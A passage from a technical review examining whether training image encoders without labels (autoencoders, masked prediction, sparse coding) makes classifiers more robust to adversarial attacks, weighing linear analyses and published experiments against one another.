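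| Data and budget | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, 0.1 | supervised linear rule | 98.7% | 66% |
| Favourable, 0.1 | one-unit autoencoder and threshold | 87% | 83% |
| Favourable, 0.1 | two-unit autoencoder and labelled linear head | 98.7% | 66% |
| Favourable, 0.1 | one-unit autoencoder on standardised data, and threshold | 98.5% | 59% |
| Unfavourable, 0.3 | supervised linear rule | 99.9% | 50% |
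| Unfavourable, 0.3 | one-unit autoencoder and threshold | 99.9% | 50% |

The one-unit autoencoder favours a robust direction over the fragile one only if the robust direction has more variance. If each of $m$ weak measurements has a class signal of size $a$ and noise of standard deviation $s$, the unit-length direction that averages them has variance $s^2+ma^2$. In the favourable case, with 100 weak measurements, this is well below the strong measurement's variance of 8. With 775 the two variances would be equal, and the unit would weight the fragile average as heavily as the strong measurement. When the noise is equal in all directions, the covariance is $C=s^2I+\mu\mu^\top$, and the autoencoder always finds the supervised direction, however fragile it is.

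The direction of greatest variance may also have nothing to do with the class. If we add a measurement of pure noise with a standard deviation of 4 (a variance of 16) to the unfavourable case, the single unit keeps only the noise, and accuracy is 50% with or without an attack.

Even the favourable result depends on the encoder's width and on how the measurements are scaled. A second unit captures the average of the weak measurements, and a head trained on labels can then rebuild the supervised rule exactly. The protection therefore came from the encoder's narrowness as much as from its lack of labels. Many engineers also divide each measurement by its standard deviation before training. Here, that makes the weak measurements dominate the leading component, and the resulting classifier is less robust than the supervised rule to the same attack in the original units.

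### Variance and class in photographs

Balestriero and LeCun state that a $K$-unit linear encoder is optimal for both objectives only if the $K$ leading eigenvectors of the similarities between images ($X^\top X$) span the same space as those of the similarities between labels ($Y^\top Y$). None of their datasets met this condition. Agreement between the objectives was close for images without backgrounds, even with an encoder a fifth as wide as the input, and fell for datasets with backgrounds, more classes and higher resolution.

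To see where class information lies, they projected Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, onto different groups of principal components and trained a network on the projected images. Training on the leading components, which held 90% of the pixel variance, gave 45% test accuracy. Training on the trailing components gave 55%, even though they held only 20% of the variance. They also found that deep autoencoders learned the leading components first and the trailing ones exponentially more slowly.

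These experiments concern clean accuracy, but they also bear on adversarial vulnerability. If images vary little along a direction, a small perturbation can reverse what that direction indicates about the class. A narrow or briefly trained autoencoder may drop such directions, along with much of the information needed to tell classes apart. A wide one trained for long enough will include them, because accurate reconstruction eventually requires them. Training longer to get a more accurate classifier may therefore also add fragile features. Low-variance directions do not always make a classifier fragile, however, because a class difference spread over many of them can still be large in total.

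### What noise and contraction do to the Jacobian

Training can also discourage sensitivity directly. Let $r(x)=g(f(x))$ be the full reconstruction and let a denoising autoencoder receive $x+n$, where $n$ is Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If the noise is small and the reconstruction already fairly accurate, a Taylor expansion of the loss gives

$$\mathbb{E}_n\|x-r(x+n)\|_2^2\approx\|x-r(x)\|_2^2+\sigma^2\|J_r(x)\|_F^2 ,$$

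where $\|J_r\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of the reconstruction's Jacobian. Denoising therefore penalises sensitivity of the encoder and decoder together. A contractive autoencoder puts the penalty on the encoder alone by adding $\kappa\|J_f(x)\|_F^2$ to the reconstruction loss. The encoder could evade this penalty by shrinking all its features, but tying the decoder's weights to the encoder's prevents that.

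In the linear case, both penalties act on each principal component according to its variance $v$. The optimal denoiser with no limit on its width keeps a fraction $v/(v+\sigma^2)$ of each component. The tied contractive autoencoder, if it has enough units, keeps $1-\kappa/(2v)$ and drops any component whose variance is below $\kappa/2$. With $\kappa=2$, it drops every component except the leading one in the favourable case, and so relies mainly on the strong measurement. In the unfavourable case, with the same $\kappa$, it keeps 90% of the fragile average and drops everything else. No setting of $\kappa$ removes that average without removing all the other directions.

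Gaussian noise shrinks the components that a linear encoder of limited width keeps, but doesn't change which ones it keeps. Balestriero and LeCun prove that the noise doesn't affect how well a linear head can then predict any set of labels, because the head can undo the shrinkage.

A non-linear encoder has more freedom to respond strongly to changes that lead from one real image to another and weakly to changes that lead away from real images. That could help against perturbations that produce unnatural images. But both penalties sum squared sensitivity over all input directions, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. One very sensitive direction may add little to the total, yet an attacker can put the whole perturbation in that direction. The same gap between random and optimised perturbations made training on noise a poor defence for supervised networks.

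### When masked prediction finds what reconstruction misses

Masking changes what the encoder keeps, even in the linear case. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, analyse data with $d$ coordinates in which one latent variable $\lambda$ affects every coordinate slightly, while the amount of independent noise varies between coordinates:

$$x_i=\sqrt{\tfrac{\beta}{d}}\,\lambda\,u_i+\sqrt{\gamma_i}\,z_i .$$

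Here $u$ is the shared direction, $\beta$ is the strength of the signal, $z_i$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\gamma_i$ is its variance in coordinate $i$. The sign of $\lambda$ gives the class. They compare a one-unit linear autoencoder that reconstructs everything with one that sees a random part of the coordinates and predicts the rest, with a fraction $\rho$ hidden on average. For a unit direction $w$, the part of each objective that rewards the encoder is proportional to

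$$\text{full reconstruction: } w^\top Cw,\qquad \text{masked prediction: } \rho(1-\rho)\,w^\top(C-\mathrm{diag}\,C)\,w .$$

Masking removes the diagonal of $C$, which contains the variance of each coordinate. A hidden coordinate's independent noise cannot be predicted from the visible coordinates, so representing that noise does not help the encoder. Correlations between coordinates do help with prediction, and in this model they come only from the shared direction. The full masked loss also has a quadratic penalty that discourages reliance on noisy coordinates.

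Medina Moreira and colleagues prove that, with enough training examples per coordinate, every optimal masked encoder points partly along $u$, even as $d$ grows. Ordinary reconstruction loses $u$ entirely in the same limit, at any fixed number of examples per coordinate. This happens if the noise variances have no upper limit, or if they have one but meet technical conditions under which the signal does not stand out from the noise. The proof assumes a Gaussian latent variable, noise variances with a positive lower limit, and a fresh mask each time. With equal noise everywhere, the advantage of masking disappears, and both methods are predicted to need the same number of examples.

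The number of different masks also matters. For weak signals, a non-rigorous calculation from statistical physics predicts that an encoder trained with $K$ fixed masks per example starts to recover $u$ when the number of examples per coordinate exceeds roughly

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\gamma^2]}{\beta^2}\left[1+\frac1K\left(\frac{1}{2\rho(1-\rho)}-1\right)\right].$$

Training with one fixed mask per example requires about 2.7 times as many examples as training with fresh masks when three quarters of the coordinates are hidden. Without random cropping or flipping, fresh masks also improved classification accuracy for a convolutional autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes. Cropping and flipping narrowed the gap because they change which parts of an image a fixed mask hides.

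Masked prediction favours many weak measurements that share a signal, which is a problem for robustness. In the favourable case above, suppose a one-unit encoder with tied weights is trained on this masked loss with three quarters of the measurements hidden. At the optimum, it gives the strong measurement a weight of 0.30 and each weak one 0.13. Masking favours the weak measurements because they help predict one another, whereas half of the strong measurement's variance is noise that no other measurement predicts. A threshold on the encoder's output is 98.4% accurate on clean examples, up from 87% with full reconstruction, but its accuracy under attack falls from 83% to 74%. In the unfavourable case, the encoder learns the same fragile average with masking as without it.

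In photographs, a pattern that is correlated across patches may be robust or fragile, because an object's outline and a faint texture can both extend over many patches. Balestriero and LeCun found that the effect of masking depends on the data. In their linear analysis, masking brought reconstruction closer to classification on CIFAR-100, but most forms of masking made the match worse on a set of handwritten Arabic digits, where the two already agreed well.

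### Class structure before any labels

A large masked autoencoder develops visible class structure during pretraining. Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, examined a 12-layer encoder pretrained on ImageNet. They took 100 images from ten classes, some similar (several dog breeds) and some different (a balloon, a mosque, a speedboat), and plotted the features from each layer in two dimensions. The classes overlapped in the early layers. Clusters began to appear around layers 9 and 10 and became clearer in later layers, even when they plotted individual patches.

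Such plots can make groups look more distinct than they are, so Shrivastava and colleagues also measured the geometry in the full 768-dimensional feature space. They used 50 images per class to find the main directions in which each class's patch features varied, then measured the smallest angle between the spaces those directions spanned for each pair of classes. These angles grew with depth. The researchers suggest that heavy masking contributes to this separation by forcing the encoder to use distant patches. The encoder's attention spanned about 80 to 120 pixels on average in every layer, while a standard vision transformer begins with more local attention. Ten classes are a small sample, but they are enough to show that an encoder can organise images partly by class without labels.

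The same researchers tested robustness after fine-tuning the encoder with labels. Accuracy fell from 89.8% under the mildest blur to 80.8% under the strongest. When they hid the patches the model attended to most, accuracy held up well until about half the patches were hidden, and was still 60.8% with 90% hidden. Features also kept their direction fairly well, with an average cosine similarity to the clean image's features of 0.79 under the strongest blur and 0.67 with 90% of the patches hidden. On a standard set of corrupted images, accuracy stayed above 75% for many kinds of corruption but fell more steeply for noise.

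This encoder was fine-tuned on labels before the tests, so the results cannot isolate the effect of pretraining. Blur and occlusion also do not measure adversarial robustness, even when attention is used to choose the patches. The results are consistent with training a model to infer an image from a quarter of its patches. Adversarial attacks on masked autoencoders give much less encouraging results.

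### Packing many features into few dimensions

In the two-case example, the fragile directions predicted the class. Reconstruction can also create fragility through the way an encoder stores information that has nothing to do with the class. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied small networks that compress $n$ numbers into $m<n$ hidden units and reconstruct them:

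$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b),$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each number stands for a feature of the data, such as a floppy ear in an image, and training uses only a weighted squared reconstruction error.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the $m$ most important features, much as principal component analysis does. Adding the ReLU lets it keep more than $m$ when features are usually zero, by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. The overlap does little harm on ordinary examples, because few features are active at once and the ReLU, with a negative bias, removes small errors.

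Before the ReLU, the reconstruction of feature $i$ depends on the input through row $i$ of $W^\top W$. Without superposition, this row has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Superposition makes the other entries small positive or negative numbers, so an attacker can change many input features at once, each in the direction that makes their effects add up. If 100 features are stored in 20 dimensions, with directions of length 1 spread as evenly as possible, the squared entries of each row sum to $100/20=5$. An $\ell_2$ perturbation can then move a feature's pre-ReLU reconstruction $\sqrt5\approx2.2$ times as far as it could without superposition, and most of that movement comes from changes to other features.

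Elhage and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 10% of the average input norm and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Gradient-based attacks worked poorly on very sparse data because the ReLU's output was usually zero (gradient masking), so the researchers calculated the best attack on each feature from $W^\top W$ instead.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment with 100 features, 20 hidden units and 30 levels of sparsity. Vulnerability generally increased with the number of features stored per dimension. When they calculated attacks as Elhage and colleagues had, the correlation was about 0.99. With a one-step gradient attack, vulnerability dipped markedly where the network stored features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. Changing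 the sparsity also changes the test data, which complicates the comparison. Their adversarial training results partly address this problem, because the training lowered both vulnerability and superposition on data of the same sparsity. Average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one they examined.

These networks never used labels, so supervised training cannot have caused their fragility. But the attacks increased reconstruction error and did not have to change a predicted class. The result extends easily to classification if a linear head reads the class from one stored feature, because the head then receives the same interference from unrelated features. The interference could be harmless if the head combines features in a way that cancels it.

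Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied classification networks trained with labels. In their synthetic task, the correct class is the one whose inputs have the largest sum, so they could check that an attack left the true class unchanged. When a linear network had to represent more classes than it had hidden dimensions, PGD found perturbations close to those predicted from the overlaps between the class representations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of the 1,000 attacks attempted at each perturbation budget succeeded. With a fixed number of dimensions, robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes rose.

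They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not necessary. Their formula for the best attack is weaker evidence than the experiments without compression. For a linear encoder, the best attack is the gradient of the score gap, $J^\top(w_k-w_j)$, and this formula holds with or without superposition. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar point and notes that the tests on image classifiers measure correlations between attacks and interference in the head, but do not identify features in the intermediate layers. Gorton and Lewis cannot control superposition in a full-sized network either, and they rely on an indirect measure for ResNet-18, an image classifier. Elhage and colleagues decline to estimate how much of real networks' vulnerability comes from superposition.

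Compression can therefore either increase or reduce robustness. The narrow linear autoencoder became more robust by discarding weak measurements. A narrow non-linear one may instead store many features in overlapping form, and an attacker can exploit the overlaps. A narrow supervised network is under the same pressure to overlap features, and removing labels from training neither causes nor prevents the problem.

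### What "not biased toward class" can mean

A reconstruction encoder is unbiased in the sense that its training does not depend on labels. Labeling the same photographs by animal, by background or at random would change a supervised encoder but not a reconstruction encoder. Reconstruction training therefore cannot amplify a direction for its usefulness in predicting a particular set of labels.

An encoder trained by reconstruction can still amplify the direction for other reasons. Differences between classes contribute to the variance and correlations of the images, as the term $\mu\mu^\top$ shows, and removing the labels doesn't change that. The encoder may therefore separate the classes without labels, and may do so using the same fragile pattern as a supervised classifier.

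A low reconstruction error does not guarantee that an encoder's features are useful for classification. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, adding a classification loss to one of each pair. For the same reconstruction error on training and test images, classification accuracy could range from about 50% to almost 90%. Medina Moreira and colleagues found that further training without masks could lower reconstruction error while making the features less useful to a linear head.

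Premise 3 is therefore true of the loss but not of every encoder trained with it. What an encoder keeps depends on its width, how its inputs are scaled, the kind of corruption and how long it trains. The premise protects a classifier only when these choices, together with the data, lead the encoder to leave out the fragile class directions.

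## Tests on small autoencoders and generative models

Researchers cannot use algebra to determine which directions a non-linear encoder trained on real images keeps, so they have to test it with adversarial attacks. Szegedy and colleagues made an early attempt in 2013.

### A frozen autoencoder on handwritten digits

They trained a sparse autoencoder with one layer of 400 units, only a few of which respond strongly to any one image, on MNIST digits. They then froze that layer and trained a softmax classifier, a linear layer that outputs probabilities, on its features. For comparison, they trained two supervised networks with two hidden layers each and three linear classifiers on the pixels themselves. The linear classifiers differed in weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

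Their attack chose a wrong label $l$ and looked for a small perturbation $r$ by minimising

$$c\,|r|+\mathrm{loss}(x+r,\,l),\qquad x+r\in[0,1]^n ,$$

with a search over the constant $c$ for a perturbation just large enough to succeed. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel, averaged over the images, at the point where the attack had reduced accuracy on the training images to zero.

| Classifier | Test error | Average distortion |
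|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, stronger weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, extreme weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Supervised, two layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Supervised, two layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Frozen sparse autoencoder and softmax head | 1.9% | 0.086 |

As the hypothesis predicts, the autoencoder's classifier needed perturbations 32% to 48% larger than the supervised networks did, at a similar test error. Two of the linear classifiers needed even larger perturbations, but they misclassified 9.4% and 20% of clean digits, which is why the comparison has to account for test error.

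But the experiment does not isolate the effect of labels. The autoencoder had one wide, sparse hidden layer, while the supervised networks had two narrower layers and no sparsity. Szegedy and colleagues didn't report results for a supervised network with a single layer of 400 units, so the width, the depth or the sparsity could explain the difference.

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, repeated the comparison with a slightly simplified attack and found a smaller gap. Fooling their autoencoder classifier took a distortion of 0.098, compared with 0.084 and 0.087 for two supervised networks of the same sizes as before. A supervised convolutional network took 0.095, and its test error was 0.9%, compared with the autoencoder's 2.0%.

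They also trained the 200-unit supervised network with Gaussian noise added to its input and hidden layers. This raised its distortion from 0.087 to 0.099 with a test error of 2.0%, matching the autoencoder classifier's distortion and error. A penalty on each layer's Jacobian, borrowed from the contractive autoencoder but applied during labelled training, raised the distortion to 0.102 at the same error. Pretraining without labels therefore increased the distortion about as much as adding noise to supervised training did. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training with such noise gives almost no protection against large perturbations.

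Szegedy and colleagues called the autoencoder classifier the most resilient of their models partly because attacks transferred to it poorly. Perturbations made for the two supervised networks fooled it on 2.0% and 2.7% of the digits, while perturbations made for the autoencoder fooled the supervised networks on 9.4% and 6.6%. Poor transfer suggests that the autoencoder has different weaknesses from the supervised networks, but a white-box attacker can search for those weaknesses directly, and the attack made for the autoencoder reduced its accuracy to zero.

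The same paper also tests a much larger encoder trained without labels, a network with about a billion parameters trained on roughly 10 million images from YouTube videos. Szegedy and colleagues put a car classifier on its last layer without fine-tuning the encoder. Small perturbations made the classifier miss cars it had previously recognised, and the researchers state that they found a visually close adversarial example for every image they tried, on this network and the others. They report neither a distortion figure for this network nor results for a supervised counterpart, so the experiment shows that the network was not immune to adversarial examples, but pretraining without labels may still have made it modestly more robust.

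### A generative model that needs no separate classifier

When a classifier head on a frozen encoder fails, the fault could lie in the head, because it was trained with labels. Goodfellow and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in 2014 when they tested whether generative training, in which a model learns the distribution of the data, makes the model confident only about inputs that look real. Most generative models of the time were unsuitable because they either needed a separately trained classifier to do well on MNIST or made predictions by a procedure that an attacker could not differentiate through.

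One test used a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a network of linked random variables that infers unknown variables from known ones. Its inference procedure was differentiable and classified digits with an error of 0.88%. Because the model needed no separate classifier, any adversarial example would be a failure of the generative model itself.

The model misclassified 97.5% of the digits under the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 0.25. In the same test, a supervised maxout network misclassified 89.4% and a linear softmax classifier 99.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that being generative is not enough for robustness, though they allow that another kind of generative training might help.

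The test has two limits. First, the generative training used labels, because a model can classify without a separate head only if the label is one of the variables it has learned to infer. Second, the perturbation budget was large. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives an $\ell_2$ length of 7, while the autoencoder classifier's average distortion of 0.086 corresponds to about 2.4. A test at this budget would not detect an advantage of the size that Szegedy and colleagues measured.

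A network of radial basis functions, whose units respond only near particular points, was less confident in its mistakes. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 1.2% in those mistakes, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore attribute vulnerability to models behaving too linearly, whatever their training objective.

### Autoencoders placed in front of a classifier

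Several claims that autoencoders are inherently robust come from experiments that used the autoencoder to clean images before passing them to an ordinary classifier, rather than from experiments that attached a classification head to the encoder's features.

Gu and Rigazio trained an autoencoder to turn adversarial digits back into the originals and leave clean digits unchanged. It removed at least 90% of the errors that existing adversarial examples caused, even when those examples came from a network not used in its training. A standard denoising autoencoder, trained only to remove Gaussian noise, did nearly as well.

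They then attacked the autoencoder and the classifier as a single network:

| Classifier | Distortion needed alone | Distortion needed behind the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, two layers of 100 units | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| Supervised, two layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Autoencoder and softmax head | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Convolutional | 0.095 | 0.038 |

Every combination was easier to attack than the classifier alone. The standard denoising autoencoder had the same weakness. Gu and Rigazio suggest that an autoencoder trained without knowledge of the classification task has more blind spots for that task. This is nearly the opposite of the hypothesis. Their experiment doesn't establish this explanation, because they did not compare the autoencoder with a front end of the same size trained on labels. It does show that how well a model removes existing perturbations is a poor guide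 to how well it resists new ones.

*Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings* makes the opposite claim. It argues that attacks use class-related information and that an autoencoder learns features without it, so those features are less sensitive to attack. This explanation is very close to the hypothesis. The experiments placed a small pretrained autoencoder before a classifier and computed gradients through both. The budgets below are on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

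| Dataset, attack and budget | Classifier alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one-step, 80 | 2.16% | 50.24% |
| MNIST, PGD, 20 | 30.63% | 71.24% |
| MNIST, PGD, 80 | 0.00% | 2.45% |
| CIFAR-10, one-step, 5 | 24.51% | 30.47% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 5 | 2.58% | 5.14% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 10 | 0.19% | 0.55% |

The gain on MNIST was large at the small budget but disappeared under PGD at a budget of 80, which is about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 scale and close to the usual MNIST budget. The gain on CIFAR-10 was small throughout.

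Two other attacks in the same experiments had no fixed budget and searched for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. On MNIST, DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear, left the combined network with 37.67% accuracy. Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack left it with 9.40%, against 8.50% for the classifier alone. Because the perturbations had no size limit, an image still classified correctly after DeepFool shows that the search failed rather than that the image is robust. The difference between the attacks therefore suggests that the autoencoder made gradients less useful, at least to DeepFool.

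The paper tests for gradient masking with transferred attacks, and the autoencoder still improved accuracy. In one CIFAR-10 test, accuracy under transferred PGD at a budget of 10 rose from 18.28% to 44.91%. But the stronger white-box attack had reduced the same combination's accuracy to 0.55%. The paper also says that smaller gradients may have contributed to the white-box results on MNIST.

The paper also tests the hypothesis more directly by attaching the classification layer to the encoder's features and training both together on the classification loss plus $\lambda$ times the reconstruction loss. Accuracy under PGD at a budget of 20 rose from 28.78% with $\lambda=0$ to 39.86% with $\lambda=4$, but at a budget of 50 it rose only from 0.02% to 0.51%. Above $\lambda=4$, robust accuracy generally fell. So reconstruction can help a little when added to labelled training, but if the lack of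 class information were itself the protection, one would expect more reconstruction to keep helping, and it did not.

Evidence from supervised networks also counts against the idea that features less related to class are safer. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) describes networks trained with a term that controls how strongly each unit favours particular classes. Raising this selectivity made the networks less vulnerable to gradient-based attacks, and a check suggested that gradient masking did not fully explain the improvement. As in the three-pixel example, features can carry class information without high class-specific sensitivity.

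In *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders*, Folz, Palacio and colleagues tried to remove class information from the gradients that attackers use. They trained a large autoencoder on about 92 million photographs without labels and froze its encoder. They then trained the decoder with labels, so that its reconstructions kept the information an existing ImageNet classifier needed. An attacker's gradient passes back through the frozen encoder, so the researchers expected it to carry information about edges and other low-level structure instead of the class.

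In white-box tests on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the defence greatly increased robustness to the one-step attack, a ten-step version of it and Carlini and Wagner's attack. None of the attacks completely fooled a defended classifier, even at the largest perturbations tested. An autoencoder whose decoder was trained without labels also gave some protection. Folz and colleagues argue that the defence does not work by gradient masking, because their network is differentiable and contains no randomness, and because attacks that use only the sign of the gradient do not depend on its size.

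A control experiment by Folz and colleagues undermines that defence. They computed the gradient at the reconstructed image, without passing it back through the autoencoder, and used it to perturb the original image. Under this attack the defended networks behaved like the unprotected classifiers. The result confirms, as Folz and colleagues say, that the autoencoder changes the gradients, but it also means that the white-box attacks had missed harmful perturbations of the same size. The control is in effect the technique that Athalye and colleagues use against cleaning filters, and an attacker who knows the whole network can use it too.

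### Pretraining for radio signals

The work on radio signals by Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues is a more direct test, because the finished classifier does not use the decoder. The task was to recognise which of four modulation schemes (ways of encoding data in a radio wave) had produced a signal, given as a list of 2,048 numbers. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the signals, copied its encoder into a convolutional classifier, and compared this with a conventionally trained classifier of the same architecture.

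The conventional classifier was nearly 100% accurate on signals with little noise. A one-step gradient attack with a budget of 0.1 lowered its accuracy by 30% or more on average, while the pretrained classifier lost considerably less. Both classifiers narrowed from 2,048 to 256 units in the same way, so the compression that the researchers credit cannot alone explain the difference. Unlike Szegedy and colleagues' test, this experiment provides evidence that the training affected vulnerability.

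The size of the effect under a stronger attack remains unclear. The attacker used the pretrained classifier's own gradient but took only one step. A one-step attack can fail because the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to the loss elsewhere within the perturbation budget, and reconstruction training could cause this without removing any adversarial examples. Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues mention similar results for other attacks but give no figures. They also tested perturbations computed on an independently trained conventional network. The pretrained classifier resisted those too, but that attack is weaker still. Many-step PGD and a gradient-free search would show whether the advantage is real.

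Pretraining also made adversarial signals harder to detect with a statistical test on the classifier's output probabilities. The pretrained classifier's outputs on attacked signals were less distinguishable from its outputs on legitimate ones.

### Sparse coding networks

The autoencoders so far compute their features in one pass. Sparse coding instead solves a small optimisation problem for every image. Given a dictionary $\Phi$ whose columns, called atoms, have length 1, it finds the code

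$$a(x)=\arg\min_a\ \tfrac12\|x-\Phi a\|_2^2+\lambda\|a\|_1 ,$$

which reconstructs the image from as few atoms as the penalty $\lambda$ encourages. No labels enter. Paiton (2019), in *Analysis and applications of the Locally Competitive Algorithm*, studied a recurrent network that does this. Each unit has an internal state $u_i$, its output $a_i$ is zero until the state passes a threshold, and the states follow

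$$\tau\,\dot u=\Phi^\top x-u-(\Phi^\top\Phi-I)\,a .$$

The last term is lateral inhibition, in which an active unit suppresses the others in proportion to how much their atoms overlap with its own. The inhibition subtracts the overlap between stored features, which was the source of vulnerability in the small networks that Elhage and colleagues studied.

The effect on the encoder's sensitivity is easy to calculate while the set of active atoms stays the same. If $\Phi_S$ holds the $k$ active atoms, the Jacobian of the active part of the code is the pseudo-inverse of $\Phi_S$. Let $\mu$ be the mutual coherence, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. Then

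$$\|J\|\le\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-(k-1)\mu}}\qquad\text{if }(k-1)\mu<1 .$$

With ten active atoms and a coherence of 0.05, a perturbation can move the code by at most 1.35 times the perturbation's length. With a coherence of 0.1, the bound rises to 3.2 times. Both bounds hold only if the perturbation doesn't switch any atoms on or off. *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also links the robustness of sparse codes to low coherence, and contrasts them with feed-forward encoders, which may amplify errors in the input. It also cites a bound on adversarial error for sparse encoders trained with labels, so the protection does not depend on training without labels.

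Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, give a geometric explanation for the robustness of these networks. If a unit applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of pixels, all the images that produce the same response in it form a flat surface. Lateral inhibition curves this surface. A gradient attack moves at right angles to the surface, and the curvature turns that direction towards the pattern for which the unit is selective. The attacker then has to add something that looks like the pattern, and Paiton and colleagues report that the network is harder to fool with perceptually irrelevant changes.

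Their explanation covers attacks that use the sparse network's own gradient, so it applies to more than transferred perturbations. But they compare units that inhibit one another with units that do not, and they attribute the benefit to how the network computes its features. A supervised network with the same inhibition might benefit as much.

*Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (2022) also reports that the robustness is found in the output of a linear classifier trained on the codes, while the codes themselves are sensitive to image distortions and, by some measures, less suited to recognition than the original pixels. The paper attributes the robustness partly to the resemblance between noise, which sparse codes tolerate, and perturbations made for a feed-forward network. This explanation covers only perturbations computed for another network. An attack adapted to sparse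 coding has to differentiate through the repeated updates, and units below the threshold pass back no gradient, so a gradient-free search is a necessary check here too.

### Attacks on the reconstruction, and gradients that vanish

Some researchers attack the autoencoder itself, with no classifier involved. There is then no label to change, and success means that the reconstruction changes. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, tried to make an autoencoder turn one image into a reconstruction of another. Aiming at the output directly only blurred it, so they aimed at the features. For an original image $x$ and a target image $t$, they minimised

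$$\Delta\big(f(x+\delta),f(t)\big)+C\,\|\delta\| ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the KL divergence between the two feature distributions for a variational autoencoder, or the Euclidean distance for an ordinary one. They used 25 pairs of images from MNIST and from a set of photographed house numbers, and tried 100 values of $C$ for each pair.

Perturbations of the size that fools a classifier barely changed the reconstructions. The reconstruction approached the target roughly in proportion to the size of the perturbation. Variational autoencoders were slightly more resistant than ordinary ones. Tabacof and colleagues conclude that autoencoders are much more robust than classifiers.

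However, the comparison depends on what counts as a successful attack. To reproduce the target image, the attacker has to move the features nearly all the way to the target's, whereas changing a class only requires moving them across the head's boundary, which may be close by. An encoder that resists the first attack could therefore still support a fragile classifier. Tabacof and colleagues found the same proportional behaviour in classifiers' scores before the softmax, and they suggest that the softmax helps the attacker by turning small changes in score into large changes in probability. But the softmax never changes which class has the highest score, so it cannot reduce the change in scores needed to flip the label.

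The attack on the output may have failed for another reason. In *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks on autoencoders often stall because gradients shrink as they pass back through the layers. Autoencoders compress their input, and training can leave some layers with weight matrices whose singular values range from large to almost zero. These values are the factors by which a matrix stretches different directions, so a gradient component that passes back through a singular value of 0.001 shrinks a thousandfold.

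In a purely linear network, this wouldn't distort the evaluation, because a perturbation in that direction would also have little effect. In a non-linear network, the response can be much stronger elsewhere within the perturbation budget, and an attack with almost no gradient to follow may never get there. Taking the sign of the gradient restores its size, as Folz and colleagues argue, but doesn't improve how well the local gradient predicts the response in distant parts of the budget.

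The remedy, called GRILL, measures how far the perturbation moves the output of every layer. If $\delta_k$ is the change after layer $k$ and $\delta^*$ is the change in the final reconstruction, the attack maximises $\delta^*\sum_k\delta_k$. The gradient of this product is

$$\Big(\sum_k\delta_k\Big)\nabla\delta^*+\delta^*\sum_k\nabla\delta_k .$$

When $\nabla\delta^*$ shrinks toward zero, the attack can still follow the gradients of layers where they have not vanished. Removing the factor $\delta^*$ and summing only the layer changes made the attack weaker.

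Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tested five pretrained or newly trained autoencoders, mostly with a single perturbation applied to all images. On NVAE, a deep variational autoencoder with near-zero singular values in many layers, the GRILL attack damaged reconstructions at least 38% more than earlier attacks did. On DiffAE, which uses a diffusion model as its decoder, the increase was about 14% to 16%. The earlier attacks had targeted the encoder's features in both models, so the weakness they missed was not confined to the decoder. The gap widened when the researchers added a defence that corrects the features at run time and let every attack take it into account. GRILL then did up to 102% more damage on NVAE and up to 78% more on a simpler variational autoencoder, where the earlier attacks had been about as strong as GRILL before the defence was added.

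GRILL brought no average gain, with or without the defence, on a masked autoencoder, which had no such extreme layers. Lost gradients are common in autoencoders but not universal, so researchers have to check each network for them.

GRILL measures damage to reconstructions rather than wrong labels, and its developers did not rerun the older experiments, but it still affects how far the older claims can be trusted. The resistance Tabacof and colleagues found under one gradient attack can no longer be taken as evidence of resistance in general. A simple change to the gradient had already recovered the missing perturbations for the structure-to-signal autoencoders. The radio-signal result is still open because it relies on a single gradient step through several layers of pooling and compression. Szegedy and colleagues' attack succeeded on the autoencoder classifier, so masking did not hide its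 adversarial examples, but a better search could still find smaller ones and narrow the gap between 0.086 and 0.065.

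## Masked autoencoders and contrastive encoders compared with supervised ones

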